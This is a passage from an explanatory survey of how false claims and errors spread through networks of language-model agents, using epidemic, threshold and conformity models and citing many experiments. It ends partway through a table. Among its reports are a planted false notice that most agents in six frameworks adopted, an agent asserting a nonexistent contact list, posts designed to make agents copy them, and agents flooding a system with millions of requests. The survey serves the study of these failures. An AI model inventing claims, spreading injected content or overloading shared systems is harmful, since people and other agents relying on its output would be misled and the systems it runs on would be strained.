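The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one other agent convinces agent i. Agent j does so with probability βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t), since i must read j, j must hold the claim, and the attempt must succeed. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is the product of the individual failure probabilities, 1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t). Subtracting this product from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds. With β = 0.2 and three neighbours that certainly hold the claim, that chance is 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49.

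The equation multiplies this chance by 1 − sᵢ(t), the probability that the agent doesn't yet hold the claim. The first term, (1 − δ)sᵢ(t), is the probability that the agent already held the claim and keeps it.

Unlike in the standard model, an agent that drops the claim gains no immunity and can adopt it again. This assumption suits agents that lose corrections when they summarise their memories, but it fits less well when an agent keeps a note that the claim is false.

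### The growth condition

When few agents hold the claim, every sⱼ(t) is small and the equation becomes much simpler. The factor 1 − sᵢ(t) is close to 1. For two small probabilities x and y, 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) = x + y − xy, which is almost exactly x + y. The chance of adoption is therefore roughly the sum of the chances from each neighbour:

sᵢ(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + β Σⱼ aᵢⱼsⱼ(t).

Written for all agents at once, with A as the table of the aᵢⱼ values, I as the identity matrix and **s** as the list of probabilities, this is

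**s**(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] **s**(t).

Multiplying by A passes each agent's value on to all of its readers. Over many rounds, this multiplies the total by an average of ρ(A) per round, where ρ(A) is the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A. It measures how strongly the network feeds back on itself. The claim's overall growth factor is then 1 − δ + βρ(A), which is greater than 1 exactly when

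βρ(A) > δ.

The product βρ(A) replaces b from the standard model and separates how easily agents are convinced (β) from how they are connected (ρ(A)).

In a full mesh of n agents, each agent reads all the others, so ρ(A) = n − 1. In a two-way star, a central agent (the hub) exchanges messages with n − 1 others (the leaves), which don't read one another. A claim at the hub reaches n − 1 leaves in one round, and all of them can send it back in the next. The number of copies of the claim can therefore grow by a factor of n − 1 every two rounds, which gives ρ(A) = √(n − 1).

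With β = 0.05 and δ = 0.3, an error grows only if ρ(A) is greater than 6:

| Network | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Growth factor | Share holding the claim in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, mesh | 9 | 0.45 | 1.15 | 29% |
| 10 agents, star | 3 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0% |
| 50 agents, mesh | 49 | 2.45 | 3.15 | 74% |
| 50 agents, star | 7 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 4% |

The mesh passes the threshold at 8 agents and the star at 38.

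This example assumes that β does not change with the number of agents. But if an agent can send only a limited number of messages, each recipient gets fewer as the number of recipients grows. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) prove in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* that the growth condition then no longer depends on the number of connections. In the 10-agent mesh, each sender's total influence is 9 × 0.05 = 0.45. In a 50-agent mesh, dividing that total among 49 readers lowers β to about 0.009, so βρ(A) is still 0.45. Whether larger groups are riskier therefore depends partly on whether each agent's total influence grows with its audience.

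### What the condition cannot predict

The condition covers only the early growth of a small error, not its eventual spread. The last column of the table comes from running the full equation until it settles. In the 50-agent star, the error "grows", but on average fewer than two agents hold it at once.

With so few adopters, all of them could easily drop the claim by chance. Chance also mattered when Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents with a similar model. When the reproduction number was 1.2, only 19.6% of runs reached seven agents. When it was 0.64, which in theory is too low for an outbreak, 4.6% of runs still reached seven. The outbreak threshold is therefore a rough guide in small groups.

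The growth condition has a more serious limit in a one-way chain. No agent's output returns to it, so ρ(A) is 0 and the condition is not met for any value of β. But if β is 0.92, a claim has a 0.92⁴ ≈ 72% chance of crossing all four links of a five-agent chain in a single pass. Xie and colleagues estimated this β for their five-agent chain, where 92% of agents ended up with the claim. The spectral radius measures whether a claim can persist by circulating, but a claim can reach the end of a short chain without circulating.

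### Fitting the model to agents

To test the equation, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each layout and chose the β and δ that best reproduced the average spread.

| Layout | ρ(A) | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
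| Full mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The fitted curves were typically within three or four percentage points of the observed ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each fit adjusts two numbers to match four data points. The fits also start every agent at the group's average after the first round, so they ignore where the codeword began.

β ranges from 0.37 to 0.92 across the layouts, but it should be similar in all of them if it described only the agents. One possible reason is that four agents repeating the same codeword don't give a reader four independent chances to copy it. To compensate, the fit would give a lower β in the mesh, where agents read the most colleagues.

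The low values of δ are also unsurprising, because a codeword isn't false and agents have no reason to drop it. The researchers also counted every round after a trial reached full adoption as full adoption, so the fit didn't account for any agent that stopped repeating the codeword afterwards. With δ near zero, almost any network with a loop meets the growth condition, and these experiments never came close to the point where growth should stop. The closest measurement of β for real false claims probably comes from Becker and colleagues, who found that uninformed agents switched to a misinformed agent's answer at a rate of 10% to 32% per turn.

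Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk, and their results support this caution. In one star network with their strictest message checks on, βρ(A) was still above the fitted δ, but final coverage was only 4%.

### A planted notice in six frameworks

In the experiment mentioned earlier with an outdated notice about a data source, Xie and colleagues tracked the spread of an error that agents could use in their work. They ran the experiment in six software frameworks, with three or four agents in each.

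| Framework | Layout | Agents that adopted the notice |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 100% |

In the star networks, adoption jumped once the hub adopted the notice. In the mesh networks, almost all agents had adopted it within three steps. Several groups included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but this didn't stop the spread.

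Messages flowed only forwards in both chain frameworks, so their spectral radius was 0, but nearly every agent adopted the notice. The growth condition therefore did not help distinguish the frameworks.

In the two star frameworks, an error that started at the hub reached 100% in both, while one that started at a leaf reached 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The model predicts that an error spreads more from the hub because the hub is better connected, but for a four-agent star it predicts only about 1.7 times as much early growth as from a leaf. The observed ratios of hub to leaf reach were about 10 in LangGraph and 6 in CrewAI.

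Authority probably explains much of the gap. A manager agent instructs workers, while a worker only sends back results for the manager to judge, so β should be higher from hub to leaf than from leaf to hub, but the model uses one β for both. In LangGraph, a worker also runs only when the supervisor selects it, so some errors planted in a worker may never have entered the conversation. If the percentages are shares of agents, one adopter in a group of four would count as 25%. Both leaf results are below that, which suggests that in many runs even the worker that received the notice didn't use it.

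Xie and colleagues also tested corrections at different times. When the correction came at step 2, an average of 1.0 rounds had already produced material containing the error ("polluted rounds"). The average was 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. They conclude that errors become harder to reverse as other work builds on them. This is plausible, but the measure counts only rounds before the correction, so it would increase over time even if late corrections worked as well as early ones. The equation can't represent growing resistance either, because δ stays the same however long an agent has held the claim.

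### Accuracy and spread in one model

Connections between agents also help them catch mistakes, and Niu and colleagues include this benefit in their model. They distinguish agents that have merely received a claim from those that assert it, and add a state for agents that remember a correction. In the simplest version, with identical agents, the reproduction number is

R = qτρ(A),

where q is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim and τ is the amount of exposure each connection provides while the sender holds the claim. Remembered corrections lower q, and faster correction of the sender lowers τ.

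Suppose that each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time and decides by a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers. If their mistakes are independent, each agent needs at least 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. With τ = 0.12 and q = 1/3, errors start to grow when agents have more than 25 neighbours, so 16 to 24 neighbours give the required accuracy without letting errors grow. With q = 2/3, errors grow from 13 neighbours upwards, so no number of neighbours achieves both. The real trade-off is probably worse, because agents running on the same model tend to make the same mistakes and so gain less from voting.

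Niu and colleagues then tested the spread with six agents running on grok-4.3. A false claim convinced an average of 0.67 neighbours when each agent had two, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five. The share was always one-third, as a constant β would predict, but the design guaranteed this. Each agent saw reliability scores for its own source and for the false report, and two of the six had a source that scored lower than the report. The model followed the scores in all 420 decisions. The test shows that more connections expose more agents when each is equally likely to adopt the claim, but not how likely agents are to believe a false claim without such scores.

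### Independent exposures and a constant β

Adding sources often doesn't make a model more likely to adopt a belief, although it would if exposures were independent. With β = 0.2, five independent exposures would convince 67% of readers and ten would convince 89%. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) finds that doubling the number of other participants from five to ten rarely changed conformity much, and that in many cases models conformed more to the group of five. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), between 55% and 65% of agents conformed in groups of 10 to 40, with no clear trend, although their instructions told them to fit in.

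Differences between claims could produce this pattern. Suppose a model never believes half of a set of claims and believes the other half with β = 0.4 per source. The average β is still 0.2, but five sources now convince it 46% of the time and ten only 50%. Extra sources add little because most of the claims the model still doesn't believe are ones it would never accept.

There is good evidence that β varies with both the reader and the claim. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models facing a unanimous wrong majority conformed more on harder questions. Larger models conformed less, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between size and conformity when they reasoned before answering. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models didn't reliably accept fewer invented claims. This may be because larger models are more likely to know the answers to test questions, but their extra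 knowledge doesn't cover something newly invented, such as a fictional division of Amazon.

How far a claim spreads can also depend on the agents' roles and the rules for passing it on. In *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*, Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025) varied these and the network, and got results ranging from no spread to 83% of agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which applies an epidemic model to rogue behaviour, accordingly treats R₀ as something to estimate separately for each deployment.

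A constant rate may still describe averages well enough. When Sikosana and colleagues let b vary over time with the sentiment, popularity and length of the tweets, their fitting error fell by only 5.5%, even with three more coefficients to adjust.

### An earlier model based on credibility

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2024) had already made the spread of a hallucination depend on what it claimed, in *Quantifying the uncertainty of LLM hallucination spreading in complex adaptive social networks*. They had versions of GPT-3.5 produce hallucinations, then tested how often another GPT-3.5 model recognised them as false. The harder a set of hallucinations was to recognise, the higher its "truthfulness" score. The hallucinations then spread through a network of 2,000 simulated university students, which were simple rule-following programs, not language-model agents.

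A simulated student can pass on a message only if the student's ability to spot falsehoods is no higher than the message's truthfulness score. The probability that the student then shares it reflects the student's willingness to share. Messages with a score of 0.375 didn't spread at all, those with 0.425 spread slowly, and those with higher scores reached almost everyone.

The lowest-scoring message failed to spread because the first student recognised it as false. The apparent epidemic threshold therefore depends on the ability that Hao and colleagues gave that student, and is weak evidence about the network. The simulated students also stop sharing a message after a while, so every outbreak ends by itself. Agents don't necessarily stop, and those in the AI Village kept repeating the claim about Heifer International.

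### Other claims and the truth

Xie's equation follows one claim at a time, but false claims often depend on one another, as the false growth rate in the Boeing report depended on the false cost figure. An epidemic model would treat these as two unrelated diseases. The equation also has no way for new errors to arise, so a claim that every agent has dropped can never return. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* uses a linear model that allows for new errors:

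**H**(t+1) = P**H**(t) + **ε**(t).

The vector **H** lists how much each agent hallucinates, the matrix P describes how strongly agents affect one another, and the vector **ε** represents the new errors added in each round. Existing errors fade if the spectral radius of P is below 1, but new errors can keep the total above zero.

The most important omission from Xie's equation is probably correction by other agents. Agents that haven't adopted the false claim can adopt it, but they can't talk anyone out of it. Suppose instead that the other nine agents in the 10-agent mesh hold the correct claim, and each convinces a mistaken agent with probability 0.05 per round. The mistaken agent then keeps its error with probability 0.7 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.44 instead of 0.7. The error's growth factor falls from 1.15 to about 0.89, so the error dies out.

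This protection requires the other agents to know the truth and say it. When o3 announced its contact list, no other agent had any reason to think the list didn't exist. The protection also weakens as the error spreads, because fewer agents are left to contradict it. Developers can't easily compensate by making agents harder to persuade, since *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) finds that methods that help models resist wrong peers also make them less receptive to correct ones.

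### When adoption needs several sources

In an epidemic model, the first source has the largest effect. With β = 0.2, the first source raises the chance of adoption by 20 percentage points, the second by 16 and the third by 13. Threshold models assume that an individual adopts something only after enough others have done so. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) describes the best-known version, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter. In his model, each person has a different threshold, and small changes in these thresholds can decide whether everyone adopts or no one does.

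Suppose ten agents all read one another. The first accepts a claim unprompted, the second accepts it once one other agent has, the third once two others have, and so on. Eventually all ten accept it. If the second agent instead needs two others to accept it first, only the first agent accepts the claim.

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, gave small models a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston and told them how many of their ten peers had accepted it. As that number grew, the chance that a model accepted the forecast followed an S-shaped curve, staying low at first and then rising steeply. Mistral-7B became more likely than not to accept a plausible forecast when about two peers had accepted it, a borderline one at about five, and an implausible one at about ten. The number of peers needed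 also depended on their reliability. Qwen2.5-3B needed three peers to accept a plausible forecast if they were experts, but more than nine if they were unreliable.

They then put 30 Qwen agents in networks with the same average number of neighbours. The claim reached an average of 67% of agents in a clustered network, where an agent's neighbours tend to be neighbours of one another, and 43% in a nearly random one. The growth condition does not predict this difference, because randomly rewiring the clustered network can't lower its spectral radius. Clustering helps the claim spread when agents need to hear it from several sources before adopting it, since an agent's neighbours are more likely to pass it to one another and then each repeat it to the agent.

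Threshold models also have different implications for correcting errors. In Xie's epidemic model, a claim fades if βρ(A) is below δ, even if every agent holds it. But when Banerjee and Moghaddas added agents that never gave up the claim and later removed them, the remaining agents all still held it. An error that could not spread from one agent may therefore survive once most agents have accepted it.

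These results come from two models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the prompt described the agents as sensitive to their peers. The agents could not check the forecast and received no competing forecast. More capable models may have different thresholds. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, one false page was usually enough to mislead Qwen3-8B, but not the Sonnet 5 agent that investigated Project Bindweed.

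## How network shape and population size affect spread

In an epidemic model, adding agents and connections helps an error spread, unless each agent's influence weakens as its audience grows. Experiments with language-model agents often give a different result. In one, rumours spread furthest in the sparsest network. On Moltbook, the largest public network for agents, most participants seem to have little effect on one another.

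### Rumours in four networks

Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini agents four rumours: that the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu is alive, that a dinosaur lives in Yellowstone National Park, that humans secretly operate language models, and that three ales a day can heal cancer. Each rumour started with one agent. On each of 500 turns, one agent read the posts it had received, wrote a new post for all its neighbours and marked each rumour true or false.

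| Network | Agents | Average number of neighbours | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 7.9 | 0.08 |
| Scale-free (a few agents have many neighbours) | 100 | 7.8 | 0.16 |
| Small-world (mostly local links) | 100 | 4.0 | 0.21 |
| Real Facebook friendships | 168 | 19.7 | 0.53 |

Rumours spread furthest in the small-world network, where one reached 50% of agents, and least in the Facebook network. But how far they spread, which ranged from not at all to 83% of agents, seems to depend more on the rumour and on who posts. Both extremes probably come from runs on the scale-free network where rumours started with random agents and well-connected agents posted more often. In those runs, the dinosaur rumour reached nearly all agents, while the agents ignored the other three. All four spread widely when they also started with well-connected agents, much as Xie's hub experiments would suggest.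 None spread widely when well-connected agents posted no more often than others.

Differences in density could explain why the Facebook result seems to contradict Banerjee and Moghaddas, who found that clustering helps a claim spread. They kept the number of neighbours constant, whereas Hu's networks differ in both clustering and density. If agents respond to the share of their neighbours who believe a rumour, one believer would have less influence in the Facebook network, where it is a twentieth of an agent's neighbours, than in the small-world network, where it is a quarter.

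The Facebook agents also had fewer turns each, since 500 turns works out to about five per agent in a group of 100 and only three in a group of 168. And every prompt listed all four rumours, so an agent could come to believe one that no neighbour had posted. The clustering result is better supported, because Banerjee and Moghaddas found it again with a second model and with claims about commuting times, although the effect was smaller. They also found that, under identical conditions, nearly all agents could come to believe a borderline claim in one run and few in the next, so a single run on each network is weak evidence.

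### The mix of models

Which models a group contains can matter more than how its agents are connected. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) describes CoevolveSim, a simulator in which 48 agents judge medical statements, such as the false claim that the hormone ethinylestradiol treats dry cough. In each of ten rounds, every agent sees how many of its neighbours agree, disagree or are unsure, along with their social roles, and then answers again. The current version of the paper reports 2,560 runs, up from 1,280 in July 2026, and covers four kinds of group, 20 statements and 32 networks, half of them random and half small-world.

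The agents ran on 15 versions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. One was a generalist, and the other 14 had further training in fields such as medicine, chemistry or cybersecurity. When all 48 agents used the generalist, giving them different roles, such as "chemist", made them change their answers more often, but they also changed back more often. The share of agents holding the most common answer rose by 3 to 4 percentage points during these runs, compared with 17 to 19 points in groups that included specialist models. Matching each agent's role to its specialism made no detectable difference to agreement, and the type of network only slightly altered the size of the effects.

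Part of this contrast comes from how much the groups agreed at the start. Copies of the generalist mostly agreed before they saw any neighbours' answers, so their agreement could not rise much. Groups with specialists began at about 70% agreement and still ended with less agreement than the generalist groups. The study measures agreement, not accuracy, so a rise can mean that more agents share a wrong answer.

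Savcisens and colleagues largely reproduced the level of agreement with a simple model that used only each agent's current answer and the mix of answers across the population. The model fit slightly worse when it used the mix among an agent's neighbours instead. This is further evidence that which agents were connected had little effect, at least among 48 agents over ten rounds.

### Agreement among 1,000 agents

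*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an August 2026 *Science Advances* study of much larger groups. The agents could settle on one of two meaningless options without a leader, a reward or any instruction to agree. The study's preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), explains how.

Half the agents start with option "k" and half with option "z". The software picks one agent at a time, shows it a list of all the other agents and their current options, and prompts it to choose which option to support. Agents have no memory of earlier turns.

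Let m be the share of agents supporting k minus the share supporting z. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent picks k is close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(Fm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. F is the "majority force", which measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose 60% of agents support k, so m is 0.2. With F = 1, the next agent picks k about 60% of the time, so the majority doesn't tend to grow. With F = 3, it picks k about 77% of the time, and the majority snowballs.

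Larger groups need a stronger force F to agree completely. When nearly everyone supports k, an agent still picks z with probability of about e^(−2F), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2F) dissenters at a time. This number falls below one when F is above (ln N)/2, which is also the threshold that De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia derive. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

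For most models, F also weakens as the group grows. At some critical size it drops below the threshold, and the time needed to reach full agreement then rises exponentially.

| Model | Critical group size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest size tested |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never reached full agreement even in groups of 50. The critical size generally rose steeply with a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. All these models date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may well have higher critical sizes.

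A group above its critical size is too large to agree completely, but most of its agents could still share an error. With F = 2, a group of 1,000 is far below the threshold for full agreement, but the formula predicts that about 98% of its agents will settle on the same option. If that option were a false claim, this would count as false consensus under any reasonable threshold.

The limit also depends on how agents interact. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), agents met in random pairs, remembered their last five meetings and earned points for choosing the same word. Nearly all populations reached agreement, and larger ones did so more predictably. Above a certain size, the same word won every time a population agreed. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The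 researchers simulated the large populations from stored response probabilities.

Groups sometimes settled on a word that their agents didn't prefer individually. Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay" at first, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Tests of a single agent can therefore wrongly predict what a group will do. But in an experiment by Yu and colleagues, where every agent could find the same articles by search, group size barely changed how many agents accepted invented claims.

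### Agreeing on a convention and believing a falsehood

Neither option is better until others choose it, so agreeing on "k" isn't a mistake, and the majority's choice is the only useful information an agent has. A false claim, by contrast, stays false however many agents repeat it, and an agent may already know it is false or be able to check. This difference could explain why more capable models followed the majority more closely here, whereas larger models conformed less on test questions with right answers.

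De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied options that models do have views about. They added a bias h to the formula:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(F(m + h))].

A bias of h = 0.2 has the same effect on an agent as moving 10% of the group to the side the bias favors. The group can still get stuck on the other side if h is small enough relative to F. With F = 2, this can happen only when h is below about 0.27.

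The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents always ended up preferring renewable energy to fossil fuels, even when most agents started out preferring fossil fuels. On whether to classify gender by self-identification or biological sex, evenly split groups moved to self-identification, but groups nearly always stayed with biological sex if about 90% of agents started there. Adding 35 agents that never changed their opinion could also push a group to the side it didn't prefer, and the group stayed there after those agents left. The researchers estimate that groups could get stuck this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma and 30% for ChatGPT.

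These were opinions, but false claims may behave similarly. If a model knows that a claim is false, h should be large and the majority easier to resist. If the claim concerns something the model couldn't have learned in training, such as whether a colleague has a contact list, h may be close to zero. The agents' choice would then resemble the one between k and z, unless they checked the claim.

### Hubs and shallow replies on Moltbook

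The software in these experiments shows agents one another's opinions and makes them respond. But agents on Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, can ignore one another. The site soon had more than two million registered agents, although *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) counted only 90,704 active ones in the site's first three weeks.

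*Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) maps who commented on whose posts among 39,924 accounts and identifies a densely connected core of 343. If the direction of comments is ignored, they link 99.9% of the accounts, but only 33.5% belong to the main group in which every account can reach every other by following comments in one direction. A claim passed on through comments could keep circulating mainly within that group.

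Removing the 20% of accounts that had commented on the most other accounts shrank the largest connected part of the network to 15% of its original size, while removing 20% at random left 78%. But an account that comments a lot isn't necessarily persuasive. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) found that four accounts, apparently run as a coordinated bot farm, wrote 32% of all comments before the platform intervened.

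Most exchanges were also very short. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. About 60% of posts received no comments. Among posts with comments, 85.6% had no replies to any comment, and 91.4% of the authors never commented under their own post. The crawl missed some nested replies, so the true figures may be less extreme.

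Agents that rarely disagree with one another will seldom correct each other's errors. An automatic classifier labeled only 0.01% of comments as disagreeing with the post and 64.6% as having no argumentative connection to it. The classifier learned from human debates and may miss some disagreement.

### Do Moltbook's agents influence one another?

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested for influence by comparing an agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post. Its later posts moved no closer in meaning to that post than to a random post from the same day. Agents also didn't shift towards the kinds of posts that had earned them upvotes, and the most prominent accounts changed from day to day. But the test measures the general content of about 20 posts at a time. An agent could adopt one false claim without changing its usual subjects,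 so these results are better evidence against broad influence than against the spread of errors.

Some studies appear to show more influence. Yee and Koh identified 10,323 cascades, most of them small and a few very large, but they counted any phrase of two to five words used by at least two agents as a cascade. Their two statistical models also give conflicting results about repetition. In one, further exposures make an agent more likely to adopt a phrase, with diminishing returns, while in the other each exposure is associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. *MoltGraph* (2026) reports that in one community, other agents commented after 97% of the comments by three accounts. Those agents might have commented anyway, and *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) likewise treats reply links as evidence of association only. *Mind Viruses* (2026) looked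 for posts designed to make agents copy them and found that one or a few agents had written most of the posts in each case.

Humans also steered some of the accounts. Ning Li reports that a security breach revealed about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and that people could post directly as any agent. Because the agents' software activates them on a schedule, Li used the regularity of their posts to estimate how much humans intervened. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, while 54.8% posted irregularly enough to suggest human prompting. Li also traced six viral phenomena, such as a religion about crustaceans, and found that none clearly began with an autonomous agent.

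Irregular timing does not reliably show that a human is steering an account, though. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active accounts they examined, but many of these accounts acted in bursts too fast for a person and probably ran on scripts. The share of human-steered accounts is therefore uncertain, and a post's wide spread on Moltbook may be weak evidence of what agents do unprompted.

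The platform's own instructions affected agents much more clearly than other agents did. Moltbook's standard set-up tells an agent to download a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and follow it. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts until it became an explicit step in the checklist, and a redesign in March halved the number of daily posts. The checklist is a hub because even an agent with no neighbours reads it, but it doesn't appear in any map of replies. A false statement in the checklist would probably reach far more agents than one in a popular post.

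## Why copies of one model make the same mistake

Agents on Moltbook that read the same checklist did the same things without influencing one another, and agents that share a model can also act alike. In an experiment Anthropic describes, 30 agents built on one model came online together to make a game, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

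According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their context, the software around them and their model. When all three match, if one agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. In another experiment, agents managing job queues on a system with limited bandwidth flooded it with automated requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents to vary more in the real world, because their contexts and models will differ more.

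Agents can choose the same branch name independently, but someone who found 18 identical names in a log could easily conclude that one agent had the idea and the rest copied it. Identical errors can be misread in the same way. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because restricting messages can stop an error from spreading but won't stop agents from making it separately.

### The same agents without messages

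Researchers can test whether agents spread an error or made it independently by running the same agents with the same prompts, tools and documents, but without messages between them. If 40% of the isolated agents make the error and 70% of the connected ones do, messages add a net 30 percentage points to the 40% that occurs without them.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) included this kind of control in a study of 13 models. The agents recommended songs from a list of 48, all newly generated so that the models were unlikely to know them. Each agent saw the titles, picked four, read their lyrics and recommended as many of the four as it liked. For each model, 1,440 agents did this without information about the others' choices. In another 16 groups of 720, agents acted one after another and saw how many recommendations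 each song had received so far. Half of these groups also saw the songs listed in order of popularity.

When Hashemi and colleagues randomly split the isolated agents into two halves, each song's share of the recommendations was almost the same in both. Once agents could see the counts, groups running on the same model developed different favourites. The first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to isolated agents did, for all 13 models with the sorted list and for 12 with the unsorted one.

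Every agent that recommended a song had read its lyrics, as the procedure required. But each agent read only four of the 48 songs, and it saw the counts before choosing which four. Hundreds of agents could therefore check the same song and agree on it without comparing it with most of the others.

*POIROT* (2026) had teams of agents vote on which member had caused a planted fault. In one set-up, a team of trading agents running on DeepSeek voted once on their own and once after reading one another's self-assessments. Reading the self-assessments lowered the group's accuracy by 49 percentage points and raised the share of unanimous votes from 0% to 55%. On their own, agents almost always named the agent at fault. After reading that most of their peers had flagged the "Fundamentals Analyst", they added it to their votes, and the group often blamed the analyst instead.

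Checking whether several groups reach the same result can't replace the control. NERDS (2026), the research group of one of the researchers behind Flint and colleagues' word-choice study, points out that groups of agents with no individual preference can reliably settle on the same word. This agreement looks like a shared bias but comes from the agents' interaction.

### The effective number of opinions

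Shared errors reduce how much a group gains from having more members. Suppose n agents each estimate a quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and the correlation between any two agents' errors is r. The variance of their average error is then

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

For m independent agents it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that would be as informative as the group:

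m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.3, m = 100 / 30.7 ≈ 3.3.

| Agents | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The effective number of agents never exceeds 1/r, however many join. For copies of a model with identical contexts and no randomness, r would be 1, so any number of them would count as one. Making a model's output more random may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which changing the randomness settings and prompts did not fix the lack of variety in a model's output.

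### Why a majority vote keeps shared errors

A vote removes errors that only a few agents make. If most agents make the same error, the vote selects it.

Suppose 10% of questions are traps, which each agent gets wrong 80% of the time, and each agent gets the other, ordinary questions wrong 10% of the time. Within each kind of question, the agents err independently. A single agent is then wrong on 17% of all questions, and the correlation between two agents' errors is about 0.31. A majority vote among five agents is wrong on about 10% of questions. With 101 agents the error rate is still about 10%, because the majority gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the traps wrong. A single agent does better on the traps, getting 20% of them right.

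The effective number makes the group look more reliable than it is here. It is about 3.1 for the 101 agents, but a majority vote of three independent agents with the same 17% error rate would be wrong on less than 8% of questions. The formula uses only the correlation between pairs of agents, while the result of a vote depends on how often most of the group is wrong at once.

*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that when agents judge from the same fixed representation of a problem, their error has a lower bound, which is above zero unless the representation determines the answer. No statistic calculated from their outputs, including a vote count, can distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one.

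When most agents get a question wrong, discussion could help if the few with the right answer persuade the rest. In *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026), which covers more than 10,000 communities of agents, exchanging messages improved accuracy on mathematics questions, and agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. But Shehata and Li (2026) found that adding agents made wrong answers more stable in groups dominated by one family of models. Their tasks included software repair and research questions that require tools. Agents may recognise a correct mathematical argument more easily than a correct answer to tasks like these, which could explain the difference.

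### How alike different models err

Different models also often make the same mistakes, so using several models may not prevent shared errors. Kim and colleagues measured this overlap using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, which had 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, which had 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

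Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Still, the results show that a second model's agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if models made their errors independently.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models classified how sentences relate, for instance whether one implies or contradicts another. Each dataset had 1,000 items, and the correct answer for each item was the majority view of 100 people.

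| Dataset | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
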